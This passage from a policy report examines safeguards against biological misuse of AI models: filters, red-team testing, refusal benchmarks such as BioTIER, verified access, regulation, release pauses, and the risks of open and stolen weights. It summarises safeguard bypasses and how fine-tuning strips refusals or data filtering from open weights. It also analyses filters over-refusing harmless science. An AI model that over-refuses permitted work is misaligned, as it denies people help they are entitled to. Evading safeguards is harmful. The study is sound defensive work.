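| Referral to authorities | Lets the police deal with someone whom a ban would only send elsewhere | Innocent work may lead to an investigation |

### Filters and the people they block

Filters do much of the blocking on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that learn from written rules which requests to stop. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This fallback still answers scientists whose harmless questions were flagged, while giving misusers less useful help.

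Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost every biology request diverted in this way. The company expected the filter to catch many harmless requests, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the filter and cut the diversions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted, so by the company's own account professional biologists cannot yet use the model for research. Anthropic published only the relative fall, so biologists cannot tell from it how often a question will still fail.

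Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that an earlier generation of filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Those filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although they added about 24% to the cost of running the model. The Fable 5 filters blocked far more ordinary traffic because Anthropic deliberately set them to stop requests that were well short of harmful, to leave a safety margin.

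Users can at least see when Fable 5 hands over a biology question. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for applying other safeguards, on work to develop advanced language models, without users being told. The company then made those safeguards visible. Researchers cannot allow for a safeguard or complain about it if they don't know it has been applied.

### What testers found

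According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards before its release. None found a universal bypass, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic suspects that no model can yet resist every attempt. People have bypassed the safeguards of hosted models, including well-protected ones.

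Anthropic believes that a report of one such bypass prompted the June 2026 government order that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored access about three weeks later with a new filter, which it claims stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That is a good result against a known technique, but it is little evidence that the filter would stop a new one.

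An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows why developers use several layers of protection. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received early versions of the model on 26 October, some with their filters switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Without filters, earlier OpenAI models had refused one set of clearly dangerous requests every time, but the new model refused them 2.1% of the time. With filters on, it refused them all, so an ordinary customer would not have noticed the difference. But OpenAI may switch filters off for trusted customers, and somebody may get past them, leaving the model's own training as the remaining protection. SecureBio reported the problem within four days. OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request even without filters, and released the model on 17 November.

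This worked because OpenAI gave the testers access to versions that the public never sees, but a developer can also decline to do so. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September, for the first time, the British government's AI Security Institute was not among those testing a new Anthropic model before release.

### Where the minimum lies

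Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company writes its own tests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on the same 542 questions, written by specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless, although many come close to a dangerous subject. The researchers asked each question ten times and repeated the test on four leading models in July.

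| Model | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July | Over 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | About 98% or more |
| Three Mistral models | 9.1% to 10.2% | About 98% or more |
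| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

The most permissive model usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Someone who also consulted five others would have got answers to 388, leaving only ten (2.5%) unanswered.

That figure overstates the problem, because the test counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, and the most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. The four leading hosted models are a fairer comparison. In July, at least one of them answered about 60% of the dangerous questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95%, and at least one of the other three answered each question that it did not refuse. All four withheld answers to about 40% of the questions, less than the 52% that the most permissive of them withheld alone. The minimum rule is therefore slightly too optimistic here, because a misuser can take each question to a different company.

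The test also leaves out what happens after the model answers. A real customer who asked hundreds of such questions might lose their account or come to the attention of the police, and refusal rates do not measure how well a company detects such customers.

Careful companies also have models with lax safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, refused 28.1% of the dangerous questions, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. It makes sense to focus protection on the most capable models if the weaker ones really are below the capability threshold. This focus also explains how the researcher in Anthropic's second biological case could carry on using the company's weaker models.

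Refusal rates change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless questions in late October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate for dangerous questions stayed at about 99%. Over about a month, the refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 for dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it continued to answer nearly all the harmless ones. A buyer or regulator who relies on the figures a company publishes at launch may therefore overestimate a model's current safeguards.

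Stricter models clearly tend to refuse more harmless questions, but the size of this effect varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 points on the dangerous questions and lost almost nothing on the harmless ones. The biotechnology company LatchBio ran its own test and found the best balance in a late version of Grok 4.6, which did much better than earlier versions and relied mainly on the model's judgement instead of filters. A school pupil or a doctor would also meet far fewer refusals than the BioTIER percentages suggest, because ten of the test's 24 harmless themes lie unusually close to the boundary with dangerous ones.

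Most other developers remain well below Anthropic's level. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the same dangerous questions. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, 64.6%, so at least eleven of the models answered more than a third of the questions. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, slightly fewer than the others.

### Verified access for professionals

A filter has to treat a vaccine researcher and an impostor alike if they send the same request. Verified access lets a company tell them apart by checking who the customer is. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public, while vetted defenders of computer systems and vetted life scientists can apply for Mythos through two separate programmes, each lifting only the restrictions that affect their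 work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a similar arrangement in May 2026, giving selected developers and US government partners access to a biology model called GPT-Rosalind.

Marshall and colleagues suggest letting verified scientists ask 149 of their 398 dangerous questions, because those concern research with legitimate uses. The other 249 concern catastrophic harm, and they would have models refuse to answer them for nearly everyone, including most scientists. RAND wants to apply the same principle to biological data. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that legitimate scientists should be the ones with access to the data most useful for weapons, while projects to produce data for curing diseases go ahead.

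A company that verifies a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer intends. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender would have passed almost any check of credentials. All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists. Verified access therefore admits some of the people most able to do harm, so it makes sense only if the company keeps monitoring what they do. Verification still helps, because a company can monitor a few thousand known researchers far more closely than hundreds of millions of strangers.

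The programmes put researchers outside them at a disadvantage. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to admit others at home and abroad. A virologist tracing a new outbreak in Lagos or Jakarta may need the model as much as one in Boston, and the next pandemic could easily begin outside the United States. Small laboratories may also find it harder than large ones to prove their credentials.

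Researchers can often turn to another model when one refuses. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) asked several models to review a technique for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and the answer from Anthropic's older Opus 5 at 75%. This was one question scored by one judge, but in that case the refusal inconvenienced a scientist without keeping the information from anyone who might misuse it. The case for strict filters is therefore weaker on routine biology than on the few subjects where the best models are far ahead of open-weight ones.

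### Cloud customers and shared warnings

Someone who wants to avoid a developer's checks can rent computers from a cloud firm and run a model there. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without completing the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an order from the end of his first term, so the department could still have completed that part of the rule, but it appears not to have done so.

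Even the complete rule would have left large gaps. It did not cover American customers, and it required reports on training a model, although a terrorist would more likely run an existing one. Foreign customers could also have avoided the checks by renting from a firm outside the United States. The rule would mainly have helped investigators after something had gone wrong, by giving them a customer's name and means of payment to trace.

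Names also matter when companies warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in safeguards. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 30% chance of noticing a misuser who uses all five. If they keep their findings to themselves, an average of 3.5 companies will fail to notice the misuser and go on providing help. If the first to notice warns the others and they all act, the misuser keeps access only if none of them notices, which has a 17% chance of happening.

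The calculation assumes that the other companies can recognise the person. An email address is easy to replace, and the operator of the reseller's platform in Anthropic's first biological case was back within days of a ban. Stronger identity checks would make shared warnings more useful but mistakes more serious, because a biologist wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to every leading model without knowing why. Companies that exclude a customer together may also face problems under competition and privacy law. Sharing descriptions of suspicious behaviour largely avoids these problems, because each company then judges its own customers. However, it protects less, since a careful misuser may behave differently on each service.

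A more general objection to monitoring is privacy, because a company has to keep weeks of conversations to find patterns across them, and hospitals, law firms and drug makers often cannot allow that. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began to introduce a system that addresses this objection, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This should satisfy a bank that fears a rogue employee. It offers less protection when the customer itself is the problem, as the resellers in the biological cases were, so Anthropic has to choose carefully which customers it admits.

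### What the law requires

After the September disclosures, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails in place. That is true of the decision to block a particular customer, since lawmakers have concentrated on requiring the largest developers to assess and disclose risks.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | How binding it is |
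|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and report critical incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
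| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan, and report incidents within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord of September 2026 | Strengthen internal monitoring, accept independent assessments and involve the board | Voluntary |

The European rules go furthest. Their main duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, August 2026). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Every signatory has to assess certain risks, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and is expected to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Most large Western developers signed at least the code's safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.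 A company that does not sign must still comply with the rules and show how it does so.

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. A developer writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan or lying about it, but not simply for choosing a weak one. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents such as stolen model weights and catastrophic harm that has already occurred. It does not require them to report a customer they merely suspect, so neither law would have changed what OpenAI had to do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

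President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). To limit misuse, the accord asks companies to strengthen their internal controls in areas including biosecurity. Panjabi objects that it lets the companies decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to appoint internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. If those standards specify what a safeguard must achieve, they will fill the largest gap in American policy, but only for companies that have signed.

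None of these rules sets a minimum share of dangerous requests that a model must refuse. Varian's negligence rule depends on a published standard of care that each party can expect the others to meet, but AI companies largely write their own. Courts might set a standard instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with both ideas but doubts that liability alone gives companies strong enough incentives. A judgment after a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm, and no company could pay for the damage.

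### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further than any of these rules required by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has better systems for flagging harmful use. Anthropic also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei warned that this delay could grow if progress by January is unsatisfactory, as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

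The release pause is close to a direct test of what one careful supplier can achieve alone. Misusers gain a new ability when the first company with inadequate safeguards offers it to the public. If every other company releases its models as planned and with weaker safeguards, then

delay for misusers = the shorter of Anthropic's pause and its lead over the next company.

If Anthropic is three months ahead of the next company, a two-month pause keeps the ability from misusers for two months. A one-year pause delays them by only three months, even though Anthropic gives up a year of sales. The delay lasts longer if the next company also has good safeguards.

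American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had no clear lead among models already on sale. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

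In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for acting first mostly because of its effect on other companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic shows that a precaution is practical, engineers choose to work there because of it, and competitors adopt it to avoid losing engineers to Anthropic. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This would raise the minimum level of precaution, which a pause alone cannot do.

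The evidence that Anthropic's example makes other developers more careful is mixed. In BioTIER, Google's models refused about 10% of dangerous questions in one generation and about half in the next, and OpenAI's improved by a similar amount. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's example was the reason, and bad publicity or the companies' own tests could have had the same effect. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 then became more permissive within a few weeks. Mowshowitz objects that a company that stays in the lead to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that it could set much the same example from second place. Recruitment also puts little pressure on developers that do not compete with Anthropic for staff, and the least careful supplier may well be one of them.

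Competitive pressure is the usual reason to expect that companies won't pause a model's release, but so far investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for doing so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend. The pause will have a real cost only if customers leave for a competitor's newer model while Anthropic's stays unreleased.

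Critics think that even major steps by one company gain little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Their estimate does not cover the release pause, which could do more against misuse because it keeps a finished model from the public. Lifland is mainly concerned about losing control of AI and argues that making that risk very small would take many years of slower development. An American lead of less than a year cannot provide enough time for that, so China would probably have to slow down too.

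## Open and stolen model weights

Every control on a hosted model depends on the model staying on its provider's computers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it could switch them off for everyone at once and later bring them back with a new filter. If it had published the weights, people would have kept their copies, and the filter would have applied only to those who chose to install it.

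### Why a release is final

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can then share the altered model. For misusers, removing safeguards is therefore a best-shot good, meaning that the most skilled of them can do the work once and the rest can use the result.

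The formula for a supplier's attraction to misusers is (1 − s) × u, where s is the share of misuse attempts stopped and u is the model's usefulness. In the example with ten providers, each careful provider scored only 0.01. For a published model, s falls to about zero, so an open-weight model that is only 70% as useful as the careful providers' models scores about 0.7, and hosted providers can't lower that score. If another developer then publishes a model that scores 0.75, misusers gain only another 0.05. The first open-weight model above the capability threshold therefore causes most of the harm, and every later developer can correctly say that its own release adds little.

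Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But people can rent computers, and smaller models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

A developer also has to decide before anyone knows what people will do with the model. Users find better ways of working with it and connect it to new tools, so it may be more useful to an attacker two years after release than in any test beforehand.

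### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

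Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The estimates may differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Raschka's figure may therefore understate the lag.

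Evaluators have published results for most of the leading open-weight models. CAISI, the American institute, examined GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and it tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model | Released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 (147.3) and GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) |
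| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best closed models |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, and with Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyberattack skills |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier |

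The result for Kimi K2.5 is less exact than it looks, since its margin of error runs from 145 to almost 155. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before. In cyberattack skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in October.

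The two institutes did not test how much GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI did find that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that in the spring's BioTIER tests, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in November, did better on those questions. In Reflection's own, broader test, Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Such refusals stop people who use the model as published, including many customers of the firms that host it, but not people who alter it.

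### When open-weight models reach the biological thresholds

Direct evidence about biology is older. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models in the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

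The lag gives a second, rougher answer. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began to treat their best models as possibly above the lower biological threshold, which covers help with known weapons. If open-weight models trail by three to ten months, they reached the same general ability between August 2025 and June 2026, so they have probably had it for at least half a year. How dangerous this is depends on whether the companies' caution was justified, and the laboratory trial with models of that generation found no clear benefit to novices.

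No model has yet crossed the higher threshold, for new weapons, if Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 correctly. If a hosted model crossed it in March 2027, an open-weight model would follow between June 2027 and January 2028, assuming the same lag. That lag is measured from a closed model's public release, and companies may reach a given score in private first, as Raschka notes, so governments might have somewhat longer to prepare if they learned of the ability early. They would have less time if biology is one of the subjects in which open-weight models trail least.

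### The unilateralist's curse

Since one release is enough, the number of developers able to make one matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several well-meaning people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them rates it too highly, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for all. In a larger group, the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

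Suppose that each of n developers has a model too dangerous to publish, and that each independently misjudges it as safe with probability p and publishes it. Then

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 23% with five developers, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty, even though none of them is reckless.

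Real developers make correlated mistakes because they use similar tests and read the same research. In the next table, each of twenty developers still makes a mistake 5% of the time on average, but the mistakes cluster in different ways.

| How the mistakes are related | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| One dangerous model in five is hard to judge, and each developer misjudges it 20% of the time, against 1.25% for the others | 38% |
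| One dangerous model in ten is hard to judge, and each developer misjudges it half the time, but nobody misjudges the others | 10% |
| All the developers make the same mistakes | 5% |

Correlation among developers helps here, although it weakened barriers that an attacker must pass one after another. If developers share a blind spot, many may publish together, but that is little worse than one publishing, and in all other cases nobody publishes.

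Developers also differ in how careful they are. If nineteen developers each misjudge a dangerous model 1% of the time and the twentieth does so half the time, the chance of a release is 59%. Cutting the error rate of the nineteen by a factor of ten lowers it to 51%, while halving that of the twentieth lowers it to 38%. *Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts Anthropic, which had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because of the weapons risk, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. A year later, according to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI still classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model of similar general ability, below its own critical level. Some of that difference comes from how the two companies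 define their thresholds.

Twenty developers is probably too many for the most capable models. The formula should count only those that have a model above the threshold and are willing to publish it. This excludes Anthropic and, at first, nearly every other developer. The number rises as others reach the threshold.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group would. Even a weaker rule helps a great deal when mistakes are independent. If a release needed two of the twenty developers to judge the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64% to 26%, and if it needed three, to under 8%. But when the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, as in the third row of the table, three developers will still agree on a wrong answer almost 10% of the time. Second opinions are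 therefore most useful from people who use different tests. However, a rule that lets the most cautious developers block a release will sometimes keep a useful and harmless model from everyone.

### China and the United States

Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, so much depends on how they judge the risk. Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, set out a framework for judging it in November 2026. They regard openness as a large benefit, but acknowledge that a developer can release a closed model's weights later and cannot undo the release. Because nobody can add safeguards after the release, they want the test thresholds for extra caution to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Their framework distinguishes "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes such as serious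 biological threats, from "yellow lines", which give early warning.

Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, has accepted the argument from irreversibility, but the framework is voluntary and Z.ai applies it to its own products. The Chinese standards committee TC260 also recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and developers' security duties, according to Tse and colleagues. China's binding rules of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in China, so they do little about what foreigners do with downloaded models. CFG raised the possibility that the Chinese government might restrict releases to protect national interests. That would put some of the most capable open-weight models out of misusers' reach, even if biosecurity was not the motive.

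American policy is no stricter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government considered banning open models in the summer and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models excludes open ones. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

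### What openness is worth

Mozilla's examples of open models have little to do with weapons. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Safety researchers also benefit, since some of AISI's work requires access to weights.

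Openness also creates competition. AISI found that one long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Open weights give countries some independence too. In June 2026 an order from one government led Anthropic to cut off customers everywhere, but nobody can take away a model that a ministry in Nairobi has already downloaded. That is the main attraction of open weights for the ministry, even though the same permanence worries biosecurity experts.

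Supporters of openness add that the extra risk is small, because attackers have other sources and still need a laboratory. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper on reducing the risk, concedes that nobody knows how much open-weight models add to the danger from closed ones. Openness may also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster, and that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

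The argument that open weights add little risk is convincing for most models now available, and for releases that only match what others have already published. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model to pass a threshold, the case that matters most under the minimum rule. Few of the benefits of openness depend on dangerous biological knowledge (a speech model for Māori needs none), so a developer might keep most of them while withholding a small part of what the model can do.

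### Between open and closed

CFG proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they have shown to be safe, using tests set by government institutes. Some developers already test models before publishing them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that an open release is unlikely to help people of low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact weapons, or highly skilled people obtain the worst ones. Such tests lower p in the formula above. But Meta was judging its own model, and CFG points out that another company can publish a similar model with hardly any evaluation.

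A developer can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes reported their cyber results on 23 July, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Waiting several months would have left time for a proper study that also covered biology, and for Moonshot to change its mind.

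Giving approved people the weights is riskier than giving them access to a hosted model. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. One careless or uncooperative recipient was enough to leak them, so the approved group is itself a weakest-link system. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of what AI agents can do in biology, recommends a form of tiered access that avoids this problem. Developers would leave the most hazardous abilities out of widely available models, and accredited researchers would get some of them through services that check identity.

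### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Most safeguards train a model not to use dangerous material it has already learned. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the sensitive subjects but performed as well as unfiltered models on others. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. An efficient version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so filtering adds little to the cost of developing a model.

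However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every combination of attacks. The models they tested were also tiny by current standards. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters and learned from more than 40 times as much text. A stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

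Filtering may matter even more for biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on the sequences or structures of proteins and genomes instead of ordinary text. They can predict, for instance, what a mutation will do. They help scientists develop medicines and vaccines, but could also help a specialist design a more dangerous pathogen. A novice would get little from them, because the output is usually a sequence or a score that takes training to interpret. Their developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for a university group to train, so there are more possible suppliers than for general chatbots and the unilateralist's curse is stronger.

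The developers of two well-known biological AI models already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3's left many viral proteins out of the open version's data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected the rest. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, though,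 and several other families showed little change.

The filtering was also cheap to undo. Further training restored the lost performance for less than $100 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate a similar cost for reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. This requires relevant data and some skill in machine learning, so filtering probably stops novices and delays specialists only briefly. Its protection would last longer if the most hazardous data were hard to obtain, which strengthens RAND's case for limiting access to them.

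Maiwald and colleagues also describe an alternative that suits tiered release. During training, a developer can confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes new services that let scientists use design tools fairly freely while the weights and data stay hidden. Each of these methods burdens the developer and mostly benefits others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, and calls the science behind such safeguards a collective good.

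### Stolen weights

A developer that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen, and the thief would then be able to run the model without filters, monitoring or account checks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
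| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees |
| 4 | The leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

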